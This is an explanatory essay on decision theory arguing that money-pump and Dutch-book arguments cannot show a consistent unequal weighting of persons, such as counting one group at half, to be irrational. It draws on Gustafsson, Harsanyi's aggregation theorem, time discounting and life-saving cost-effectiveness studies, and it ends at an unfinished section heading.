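# Why money-pump arguments cannot penalize a consistent unequal weighting of persons

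## What is a money pump, and what is an unequal weighting of persons?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person or a government, should choose given what it wants and what it believes. Decision theorists mostly ask whether an agent's wants are consistent with each other, not whether they are good. One test of consistency is the money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it had at the start, minus a payment. Many decision theorists hold that an agent open to such a series has irrational preferences, whatever those preferences are about.

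Agents whose choices affect other people also have to decide how much each person's welfare counts. A government might count a foreigner's welfare at half of a citizen's when it decides where to send vaccines. This looks plainly wrong to many people, but a money pump can't show that it is a mistake of logic. Although money-pump arguments need no moral premises, they work only against preferences that conflict with one another, and always counting a foreigner's welfare at exactly half of a citizen's creates no such conflict.

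### Preference, utility and coherence

Someone who prefers X to Y has, roughly, a standing disposition to choose X when both are available. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) recommended this reading in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and treated particular choices as evidence of the disposition. The reading matters because people change their minds, and someone who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday may have had an orderly ranking on each day.

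A ranking is often not enough to decide by, because it gives only the order of the outcomes. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a congressman, Wright, who has introduced a bill for federal aid to schools with a clause against racial discrimination. The bill has a one in three chance of passing with the clause and is practically certain to pass without it. Wright likes the full bill best, the weakened bill next and defeat least. He can't tell from this ranking alone whether to fight for the clause, because he also needs to know how much more he values one outcome than another.

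A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a risky option is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Suppose Wright places the weakened bill halfway between the full bill and defeat, so that he can score the full bill 2, the weakened bill 1 and defeat 0. Fighting for the clause is then worth (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 0 = 2/3, and dropping it is worth 1, so he should drop it. He should fight only if the step from the weakened bill to the full one matters to him more than twice as much as the step from defeat to the weakened bill. Only the relative sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for longitude.

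An agent's preferences are coherent, in the sense that matters from here on, if they are complete, transitive and representable as maximizing the expected value of one utility function. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the fullest recent defence of the method, lists four axioms that together guarantee such a representation for options with finitely many possible outcomes:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
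- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third option to the same gamble with Y in the place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and some other gamble between them loses to Y.

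Gustafsson finds what he considers compelling money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he has only an argument that is almost a money pump. Continuity rules out any outcome being infinitely worse than another, and Davidson and colleagues conceded that a person might rank death by tiger that way.

### The dean and the three contracts

The simplest money pump works on preferences that form a cycle. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts for a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the higher rank is worth the slightly lower salary, and B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the salary gap between those two is large enough to outweigh rank.

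The candidate starts with an offer of contract A. For $20, the dean will exchange it for C, which the candidate prefers, so the candidate pays. For another $20, the dean will exchange C for B, and the candidate pays again. For a third $20, the dean will exchange B for A, and the candidate pays once more. The candidate now has A again and $60 less, and still prefers C to A, so the dean can start over.

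Each payment has to be small enough for the agent to think the exchange worthwhile. To guarantee that such a payment exists, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however thin, and so would give up something to get it. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about, not just money, and Gustafsson adds in a footnote that a person who does not prefer having more money does nothing irrational in freely losing it. He also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality.

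### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is the counterpart of a money pump for beliefs. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example with two bets. An agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 that some statement is true and 0.51 that it is false. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, the agent spends $1.02 and collects only $1, since exactly one ticket must win. If the two degrees of belief added up to less than 1, say 0.49 each, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent, who would take in 98 cents and owe $1.

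The same method works against any violation of the basic laws of probability. Conversely, if an agent's betting rates obey those laws, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees it a loss. Lehman and Kemeny proved this converse independently in 1955, according to a longer entry in the same encyclopedia, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*. Without the converse, the argument would have little point, because an agent that obeys the laws might be as exposed to a guaranteed loss as one that violates them.

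The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay "Truth and Probability" mentioned in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea central in *La prévision* (1937), which identified degrees of belief with betting rates and called them "coherent" if they were immune to a Dutch book. The version for preferences came from Davidson and colleagues, who told a story in which a cynical department head repeatedly charges a Mr. S. $25. They credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

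All of these arguments judge a state of mind by the choices it leads to. A 2019 blog essay, *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, compares this to the biblical test for false prophets. An agent is exploitable if it can be led, through choices it accepts, to a sure loss by its own standard. Proponents conclude that a pattern of preference or belief that leaves an agent exploitable is irrational. The argument doesn't require anyone to disapprove of the candidate's taste in jobs, or to have a view on whether rank should matter more than salary. Davidson and colleagues hoped to state formal conditions that any rational pattern of preference must meet, and they explicitly denied that any particular principle of value follows from such conditions.

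### Does exploitability show irrationality?

Philosophers have long disputed the step from "this agent could lose" to "this agent is irrational", and Christensen (1996) noted that many of them see it as a non sequitur. No clever bookmaker knows everyone's degrees of belief and can force them to bet. Frederic Schick raised a related objection to the money pump in 1986, arguing that after a trade or two the victim may see where the trades are leading and refuse to continue.

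Foresight defeats the dean's scheme described above, but it does not defeat a version from Gustafsson, adapted here to the same example. The dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep A and close the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the candidate refuses that too, he will offer C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backward. At the last step the candidate would take C, preferring it to A. The middle step is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the opening demand in effect a choice between B and A minus $20. The candidate prefers A minus $20, and so loses $20 because of having foreseen every later offer.

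Others reply that the irrationality does not depend on the loss. The philosopher David Lewis held that a person open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational even if no bookmaker exploits it. Similarly, Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the trades are unnecessary, because Mr. S. could choose once from all three jobs and, whichever he took, he would prefer another. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, also rejects this argument. He argues that what a person prefers between two options need not determine what the person prefers among three. He borrows John Broome's character Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home (because staying would be cowardly), and staying at home to Rome. Offered all three, Maurice can go to Rome contentedly.

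Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, takes a middle position. An agent competent in logic and mathematics falls into these traps only if it decides on each offer separately instead of settling them all together. He concludes that the arguments give an agent reason to satisfy the constraints if it means to take decisions one at a time. Hardly anyone can bind all their future choices in advance, so nearly everyone meets that condition, and on his reading the arguments keep a good deal of practical force.

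The case of unequal weights does not depend on who is right in this dispute. We can grant defenders of money-pump arguments that every exploitable pattern of preference is irrational. If Schick or Levy is right, the arguments show fewer patterns to be irrational, and an unequal weighting is even less vulnerable to them.

### An agent that counts group B at half

Take an agent that has to choose among public policies affecting two groups of people, A and B. It adds up the welfare that each policy would bring to the members of group A, adds half of the welfare that the policy would bring to the members of group B, and picks the policy with the highest result:

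V = W<sub>A</sub> + ½ W<sub>B</sub>

The agent multiplies each person's welfare by 1 or ½ before adding the results up, and these multipliers are its weighting of persons. They imply an exchange rate, which is the amount of one group's welfare that the agent would give up for one unit of the other's. Here the rate is two units of B's welfare for one of A's, or two B lives for one A life if the lives contain equal welfare. When policies have uncertain results, the agent ranks them by the expected value of V.

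Suppose the agent can build one clinic, either in a district where it would bring 10 units of welfare to group A or in one where it would bring 16 units to group B. The agent gives group B's welfare half weight, so it scores the options 10 and 8 and builds for group A. An agent with equal weights would build for group B. Group B's welfare still counts for the first agent, which would score the options equally if group B stood to gain 20 units and would build for group B at 21.

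The weighting is also fixed across contexts, times and descriptions. The agent applies the same weight of one half in decisions about clinics and about flood defences, this year and next, and whether a report describes people as members of group B or lists them by name. Real discrimination is rarely this consistent, and an agent whose weight varied between a half and a third depending on the wording of the question would be a different case.

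Favouring one group in practice does not always involve unequal weights. If a drug does twice as much good for patients in group A, an agent that counts everybody equally will also send it to them first, because the welfare figures already include the difference. An unequal weighting is a further difference in how much the agent counts each group's welfare once it has been measured. The example therefore needs an interpersonal scale, a common measure for comparing different people's welfare. If someone measured group B's welfare in units twice as large, every figure for B would halve, the multiplier would become 1, and the same preferences would look egalitarian. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that measuring one individual's preferences does not commit anyone to such comparisons between individuals. The example stipulates that the units are equal.

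Now suppose that a policy takes 16 units of welfare from group B and gives 10 to group A. Total welfare falls by 6, but the agent values the policy at 10 − 8 = 2 and adopts it. A hundred such policies would leave group B down 1,600 units and group A up 1,000, which the agent would count as a gain of 200. Members of group B could fairly say that the agent had sacrificed them, but not that it had been fooled, because every policy gave it more of what it valued.

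The dean's candidate, by contrast, prefers more money to less, and so ranks the final state, contract A with $60 gone, below the starting state. Likewise, a loss of group B's welfare is a loss by the policy agent's own standard only to the extent that the agent cares about it, and the agent gives it half weight. If a series of trades left group A where it was and took 16 units from group B, the agent would be 8 units worse off by its own count. If the agent had willingly accepted every trade, this would be a genuine money pump, with B's welfare lost instead of money. A critic who wants to use the money-pump argument against unequal weights has to find such a series.

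## Why can no series of trades exploit a fixed unequal weighting?

No such series exists, and the proof is short. Suppose that the policy agent also cares about its own money, m, measured so that one unit of money matters to it as much as one unit of group A's welfare. It then ranks states of affairs by

W = W<sub>A</sub> + ½ W<sub>B</sub> + m

The agent accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower W, so W can't end lower than it started, however many trades there are. A money pump would have to return both groups to their starting welfare and leave the agent short by some payment. That outcome would lower W by exactly the amount of the payment, so no series of accepted trades can lead there. Nor can a series leave group A where it was and take 16 units from group B, because that would lower W by 8 units.

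Suppose both groups start with 10 units of welfare, so W is 15 before counting any money. An exploiter offers 2.1 units for group B in exchange for 1 unit of group A's, and the agent accepts because W rises to 9 + 6.05 = 15.05. To return both groups to where they started, the exploiter must now get the 2.1 units back for 1 unit of A's welfare. The agent refuses because it values those 2.1 units at 1.05 units of A's welfare. It would accept 1.05 units or more for group A, but that would leave W at 15.05 or higher, above the original 15.

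Exploitation has to be measured by the agent's own standard, W, though a critic might object that an agent with these weights will adopt policies that lower total welfare. If a loss by someone else's standard counted as exploitation, everyone would be exploitable. An agent with equal weights would adopt a policy that takes 10 units from group A and gives 12 to group B, and each such policy loses 4 units by a standard that gives group B half weight. The money-pump argument can do without moral premises only because the victim agrees that it has lost.

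### The same proof for any weights

The proof does not depend on the number ½. For example, three policies might give groups A and B the following amounts of welfare: P (10, 0), Q (6, 6) and R (8, 5). The table gives their scores when A's welfare has full weight and B's weight varies.

| Weight of group B | P | Q | R | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 24 | 23 | Q, R, P |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 13 | R, Q, P |
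| ½ | 10 | 9 | 10.5 | R, P, Q |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | P, R, Q |
| −1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | P, R, Q |

Equal weights and half weight for B rank P and Q in opposite orders, but neither ranking contains a cycle. No row of such a table could, because ordering numbers by size cannot produce a cycle. If the dean from the contracts example tried his scheme on the half-weight agent, he could start it on Q, charge it up to 1 unit to move to P, and then charge it up to half a unit to move to R. The trading would stop there. He would have collected at most 1.5 units, and the agent would hold a policy worth 1.5 units more to it than Q. The agent with equal weights would start on P, pay up to 2 units to move to Q and up to 1 to move to R, and also stop there.

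The last two rows describe agents that most people would find appalling. With a weight of zero, the agent would let anyone destroy group B's welfare free of charge, which is a loss to group B but not to the agent. With a weight of −1, the agent would spend up to 5 units of money to make group B 5 units worse off. It would get what it paid for each time and would never pay to undo the harm. When both weights are positive, the agent also respects the Pareto condition, because it can't trade its way to an outcome that is worse for one group and no better for the other unless somebody compensates it. Equal weights are no safer from exploitation than half weight, since the same short argument applies to both.

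### Bets and plans

When results are uncertain, the agent accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower the expected value of W. Suppose the agent can give up 4 units of group A's welfare for flood defences that will bring group B 20 units if a flood comes. If the chance of a flood is one half and B's weight is one half, the defences add ½ × 20 × ½ = 5 to expected W, which is more than the 4 given up, so the agent builds them. If no flood comes, it loses 4 units, but this loss was not certain. To make it certain, an exploiter would have to add further bets that the agent also accepts. Such a set of bets, a Dutch book, would lower W in every outcome and so would lower expected W. But expected values add, so bets that each leave expected W no lower can't lower it together.

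Kemeny and Lehman's converse Dutch-book theorem has the same kind of proof. It states that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose betting rates obey the laws of probability. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* describes the result as easy to show "by considering expectations". Someone whose degree of belief in a statement is q will pay qS for a ticket that pays S if the statement is true. Given that degree of belief, the expected gain is q(S − qS) − (1 − q)qS, which is zero. Any finite collection of such bets also has an expected gain of zero, so it cannot lose in every possible case, because its expected gain would then be negative.

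The theorem requires a careful definition of a sure loss. A person who is 90% confident of something that happens to be true will lose by betting against it, and one remedy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to ignore losses that depend on contingent facts. The policy agent's weights multiply the stakes but don't change the probabilities. So if it believed both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51, a bookmaker could take its money, but he could also take money from an egalitarian with the same beliefs.

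Trades can also come one after another, with the agent learning new information in between. A decision tree represents these choices and chance events as a branching diagram. The expected W of a plan is the sum, over the branches that chance may open, of each branch's probability times the expected W of what the agent would then do. Suppose the agent starts with the best plan, reaches some branch, and finds that another continuation has a higher expected W. Including that continuation in the original plan would have raised the plan's expected W, so the original plan wasn't the best. This argument assumes that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way when it learns something, and it applies to every branch that had a nonzero probability at the start.

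Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be money for either clinic in the earlier example, where the half-weight agent values group A's clinic at 10 and group B's at 8. Before the toss, the agent values the plan to build for A at 5 and the plan to build for B at 4. If the toss comes up in favour of funding, the values return to 10 and 8. The uncertainty halved both values, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

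Some ordinary preferences fail this test. Yudkowsky (2017) adapts the Allais paradox in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on why anyone should reason with expected utility. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair offered only if a coin toss goes well. Before the toss, a person with both preferences will therefore pay a penny to set a switch to the $5 million gamble, and if the toss goes well, will pay another penny to set it back. That person has then wasted two cents, however they value money. The half-weight agent has no such pair of preferences.

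The simple proof compares the state after the last trade with the state at the start, so it does not cover an endless series of offers, which has no last trade. Critics have used such series to argue that money pumps prove too much, because these series seem to exploit even agents that maximize expected utility. Gustafsson replies that these agents escape if they use foresight. His reply also applies to agents with unequal weights, since they too maximize expected utility.

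### Two exchange rates under one roof

Now suppose a hospital has two offices that decide who gets what. The first counts group B's welfare at half of A's, and the second counts everyone equally. Both groups start with 10 units. The first office can give up 1.9 units of B's welfare for 1 unit of A's. It counts this as a gain of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and makes the trade, which moves A to 11 and B to 8.1. The second office can then give up 1 unit of A's welfare for 1.1 units of B's. It counts this as a gain of 0.1 and makes the trade. Group A is back at 10, but group B has fallen from 10 to 9.2.

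The hospital has lost 0.8 units of B's welfare and gained nothing in return. Its score has fallen from 15 to 14.6 on the first office's measure and from 20 to 19.2 on the second's, so both offices now agree that the outcome is worse. The first trade would not have gone through if both offices had used equal weights, and the second would not have if both had used half weight, since 1.1 units of B's welfare would have counted for only 0.55. The loss gives the hospital a reason to use the same rate in both offices, whichever rate that is.

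Yudkowsky makes the same point with Robert, an administrator who has $100 million to spend. Robert can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save 3 lives, pay $1 million for a child's liver transplant and save 1, or train nurses in hygiene for $10,000 and save an expected 100. If he wants only to save as many lives as possible, his choices must fit a single price per life, say $500,000, with some allowance for projects that cost more than he has left. Otherwise he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

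Then Yudkowsky lets Robert count a 10-year-old as worth five 70-year-olds. Robert will now move $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children. This saves 6 fewer lives but fits his values, because he counts 2 children as worth 10 old people. He would be wasting money if he traded 8 old people for 2 children in one ward and 1 child for 2 old people in another, because he could then rearrange his spending to save more people of one age and no fewer of the other. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a Robert who values girls above boys. The relative values must be consistent but need not be equal. He adds that valuing all human lives equally is utilitarianism, a separate philosophy, and concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs.

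Real spending on safety looks much more like the two offices than like one consistent Robert. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) gathered estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the median measure against injuries $48,000, and the median control on toxic substances $2.8 million. Tengs and John Graham then studied the 185 measures with national figures. Tengs reported in 1997 for the think tank NCPA that these cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life, and Tengs estimated that the misallocation led to about 60,000 avoidable deaths a year.

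In one of her examples, screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening programme would have covered the fifth of these newborns who were missing out and given them 192 more years of life between them. At $5.4 million per year of life, the people near the plants would have lost about three days. Most of us would readily make that switch. But a government that counted a year of life near a phosphorus plant as worth more than about 23,000 years of a black newborn's could refuse without contradicting itself, so the objection would be to its weights.

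The 60,000 lives are therefore a loss to someone who values every year of life equally. They would be a loss under any positive weights only if the money moved between measures that protect the same people, or if spending ran at conflicting rates, as the two offices' did. Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and whether anyone had implemented it. This makes a deliberate weighting an unlikely explanation, but it remains possible because the measures protect different people.

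The size of the loss is also in doubt. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185 had never come into force. Yet Tengs had said that the study assumed no implementation for only 20 measures. The study must therefore have reallocated money to other programmes from at least 59 unused rules, though nobody was spending that money. It also listed some measures more than once, including the controls at phosphorus plants, which appeared five times. It left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems.

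Heinzerling's last complaint is about how the study weighted persons. The study, famous for measuring wasted lives, counted years of life rather than lives, so it valued saving a young person above saving an old one. It also discounted future years at 5% annually, so preventing a death 30 years away counted as saving less than a quarter of a life. Heinzerling objects to this unequal weighting on moral grounds, as contrary to norms of equality and to how parents care about their children's future. She doesn't argue that the weighting is inconsistent, and with a constant discount rate it is consistent.

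### Weighting people by when they live

Discounting at 3% a year means dividing a benefit by 1.03 for every year until it arrives. A person living 50 years from now then counts for 1/1.03<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.23, of a person living today. Heinzerling points out that at 5%, the death of a billion people 500 years from now matters less than one death today; it counts for about a fortieth as much. Nobody can turn this weighting into a money pump, though many people would call it monstrous.

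The weights change over time, but they all grow by the same factor. In 50 years' time, the person who now counts for 0.23 will count for 1, and everyone else's weight will also have been multiplied by 1.03<sup>50</sup>. Every option's score is therefore multiplied by that same number, so the agent still ranks its options in the same order.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans the best way to spend a fixed stock over a lifetime will still think that plan best later on. He showed that if the discount depends on how far off a date is, the person will always confirm the plan only if the discount rate is constant, which gives a discount function of the form k<sup>t</sup>. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Strotz had in mind one person's consumption at different dates, but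 the mathematics is the same if different people live at those dates.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't have this form. The discount is steep for the near future and shallow for the distant future, so that a ten-year wait matters a good deal if it starts now and much less if it starts in a century. Suppose an agent counts people who live t decades ahead at 1/(1 + t). In 2030 it must choose between programme X, which brings 10 units to people living in 2050, and programme Y, which brings 14 units to people living in 2060:

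| Year of decision | X, hyperbolic | Y, hyperbolic | X, at 3% a year | Y, at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.33 | 3.50 | 5.54 | 5.77 |
| 2040 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 7.44 | 7.75 |

The agent that discounts at 3% prefers Y in both years, but the hyperbolic agent prefers Y in 2030 and X in 2040. If the hyperbolic agent holds X in 2030, it will pay 0.1 units to exchange X for Y, and ten years later it will pay another 0.1 to change back. It then has the programme it started with and 0.2 units less.

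An agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first. Strotz recommended this kind of foresight, which he described as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. He also suggested binding oneself in advance, as Odysseus did. Neither strategy gives full protection. Suppose the agent starts with Y and knows that in 2040 someone will offer it X for 0.1 units and that it will accept. In 2030 it prefers keeping Y at a cost of 0.1 to getting X at the same cost, so it will pay 0.1 now to have the later offer withdrawn. It will then have paid for Y, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing both offers.

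Strotz also distinguished two reasons why a date might matter. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. Only the first kind of weight changes as the day approaches. An agent could therefore give half weight to everyone born after 2050, with no smooth discounting, and never reverse its preferences. Discount rates can even vary irregularly from year to year. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* gives a schedule with rates of 10%, 6%, 5%, 7%, 7% and 5% in successive years. Plans made under this schedule stay consistent because each rate is tied to a calendar year rather than a length of delay.

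To avoid exploitation, an agent has to discount money at the same rate as welfare. Suppose it discounts the welfare of future people at 3% a year but values a payment the same whenever it is made. It will sell a unit of welfare due in 50 years for 0.24 units of money today, and in 50 years it will buy the unit back for 0.99, losing 0.75. If it also discounted payments at 3%, it would value the early 0.24 at about 1.05 by then and would come out ahead by its own accounting.

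### What has to stay fixed

The proof requires a single function W that ranks the outcomes of every choice in the series. The weights in W can be as unequal as anyone likes, and W as a whole can grow or shrink by a common factor over time, as it does under constant discounting. But the ratio of any two people's weights, or of a person's weight to the value of money, must stay the same from one choice to the next. It can't depend on the date of the decision, the office that makes it, the other options available or how a report words the options. If the agent weights everyone equally when a report lists people's names, but gives some of them half weight when a report calls them "group B", it will pay up to 1 unit to move from Q to P after one report and up to 2 units to move back after the other. The scale on which the agent compares people's welfare must also stay fixed.

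The weights may still depend on facts about people that change, but the rule has to specify which moment counts. Suppose a citizen and a foreigner will each receive 20 units of welfare in 2035, and the foreigner will become a citizen in 2032. The agent counts foreigners at half and goes by each person's status on the day of the decision. In 2031 it accepts a trade that takes 10 units from the foreigner and gives 6 to the citizen, which it scores as 6 − 5 = 1. In 2033 it accepts a trade that takes 8 units from the original citizen and gives 10 to the new one, which it scores as 10 − 8 = 2. The new citizen is back at 20 units, and the original citizen is down to 18. Going by people's status in 2035, when the welfare arrives, would have blocked the first trade, and counting the foreign-born at half for life would have blocked the second.

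## Do coherence theorems say anything about how much each person counts?

The half-weight policy agent adds up weighted welfare because the example stipulates it. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that derives this weighted sum from premises that look much weaker: society and each of its members have coherent preferences, and society agrees with its members whenever they all agree. If coherence could settle how much each person counts, we should expect this theorem to show it. The theorem shows that society must give each person some weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

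### Three premises and a weighted sum

The theorem is about prospects, which give chances to possible outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state its premises in terms of goodness, where Harsanyi wrote of preferences:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
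- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is the Pareto condition, applied to prospects as well as to certain outcomes. From these premises it follows that some utility function W represents the overall ranking and has the form

W = a<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub> + b

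Here U<sub>1</sub> is the first person's utility, a<sub>1</sub> is that person's weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The utilities are the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, which use gambles to measure outcomes. If a strawberry is exactly as good for someone as a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the banana's and the coconut's.

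### A proof for Ann and Bob

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people sharing out fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can score a banana 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, which gives it a utility of 0.6. Suppose also that a strawberry has a utility of 0.9 for Bob. On the overall scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. We want to find x, the overall score of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

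Let w be the overall score of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and let v be the score of the reverse. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the Pareto condition, this outcome is as good overall as a 60% chance of the outcome that scores w and a 40% chance of two coconuts, which score 0, so it scores 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores 0.9v.

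Next, compare two ways of using a coin. We could give both people their fruit on heads and two coconuts on tails. Or we could give Ann her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry on tails. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple under either arrangement, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither of them has any reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. By the Pareto condition the two are equally good overall. One scores ½x and the other ½(0.6w) + ½(0.9v), so

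x = 0.6w + 0.9v

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's, with w and v as the weights. The same argument with two bananas gives w + v = 1. The Pareto condition also requires w to be above 0, because a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is better for Ann than two coconuts and no worse for Bob. For a similar reason, w is below 1.

That is all the premises imply about w. If w is ½, Ann and Bob have equal weights on these scales and x is 0.75. If w is ⅔, Bob has half Ann's weight and x is 0.7. If w is 0.99, Bob has 1/99 of Ann's weight. To choose among these numbers, we would have to say how good it is for Ann to get the banana while Bob gets the coconut, and a person who thinks Bob matters less will answer differently from one who doesn't.

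### What each premise contributes

The adding comes from the expected-utility axioms. Expected utility adds across the possible results of a coin toss, and the Pareto condition lets us replace two people who benefit together with two people who benefit on different sides of the coin. Without the axioms for the overall ranking, that ranking need not be a weighted sum. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may reasonably violate them, because tossing a coin for a good that can't be divided may be fairer than giving it to one person outright. No weighted sum allows for this preference, because the toss's score is the average of the two outcomes' scores and can't be higher than both. But someone who rejects the axioms on these grounds has no argument from coherence for equal weights either.

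The signs of the weights depend on how strong a Pareto condition we assume. Pivato condenses the results into a single theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. The last column of the table applies these results to group B's possible weights when group A's weight is 1.

| Condition | What it requires of society | Weights | Lowest-ranking example it allows for B |
|---|---|---|---|
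| Pareto indifference | Indifference whenever everyone is indifferent | Any sign | −1 |
| Semistrong Pareto | Also, to rank p at least as high as q whenever everyone does | Zero or positive | 0 |
| Strong Pareto | Also, to prefer p if, in addition, someone prefers it | Positive | ½ |

Strong Pareto therefore rules out the government that harms group B for the sake of it and the one that ignores group B. It allows a weight of 1, ½ or even one millionth. Mongin and Pivato write in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights need not be equal and that each observer might bring a different set. He later proposed choosing everyone's utility scale so that the weights came out equal. Mongin and Pivato reply that no assumption of the theorem justifies this step, and they regret that he gave up his earlier view.

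Sometimes the weights aren't unique. If two people have identical utility functions, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same overall ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5, because only the sum of the weights matters. To determine the weights, we need what economists call independent prospects, which means that each person has a preference between some pair of prospects about which everyone else is indifferent.

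The theorem's premises don't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if society violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum. This makes the theorem more relevant to real institutions, but it doesn't constrain the weights any further.

A more serious limitation is that everyone has to assign the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe a case where Ann and Bob differ both in what they want and in how likely they think various events are, so no coherent overall ranking can satisfy the full Pareto condition. If we keep only Pareto indifference, one option is to give Bob a weight of zero and adopt Ann's beliefs and wants as society's own, which would make Ann a dictator. In this case, if a demand for coherence supports any weighting, it supports an extremely unequal one.

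### Weights and the efficient frontier

The weights have a geometrical meaning. On a graph with group A's welfare on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical, each available policy is a point. A point is efficient if no available alternative is better for one group and no worse for the other. The efficient points form the frontier.

An agent with positive weights always picks an efficient point. If some alternative were better for one group and no worse for the other, it would have a higher weighted sum, so the agent would have picked it instead. The half-weight agent therefore never chooses an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one. Group B can still complain that it got too little, but the two groups have no shared complaint that the agent wasted something.

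Suppose resources allow any combination of welfare up to the curve W<sub>A</sub>² + W<sub>B</sub>² = 100. An agent with equal weights gives each group about 7.07 units, for a total of 14.14. The half-weight agent gives group A about 8.94 and group B about 4.47, for a total of 13.42. At that point, each small gain for A means a loss twice as large for B, which matches the agent's exchange rate between them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of bargaining among agents with different goals, states the general result that maximizing a weighted sum selects the point where the slope of the frontier matches the weights.

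Conversely, each point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum, so efficiency doesn't determine which weights to use. The point that maximizes total welfare is one efficient point among many, and moving to it from the half-weight agent's choice would take 1.87 units from group A.

When there are only a few options, a choice reveals even less about the weights. The three policies compared earlier gave groups A and B (10, 0), (6, 6) and (8, 5). The (8, 5) policy is best whenever group B's weight is between 0.4 and 2 times group A's, so an egalitarian agent and one that gives group B half weight would both pick it. Also, if the frontier has dents, which can happen only when the agent can't use lotteries, some efficient policies may not be best under any weighting. For example, a fourth policy that gave (7, 5.2) would be efficient among the pure options, but it would not be best under any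 weighting, because a coin toss between (6, 6) and (8, 5) gives an expected (7, 5.5).

### Half the weight or half the welfare?

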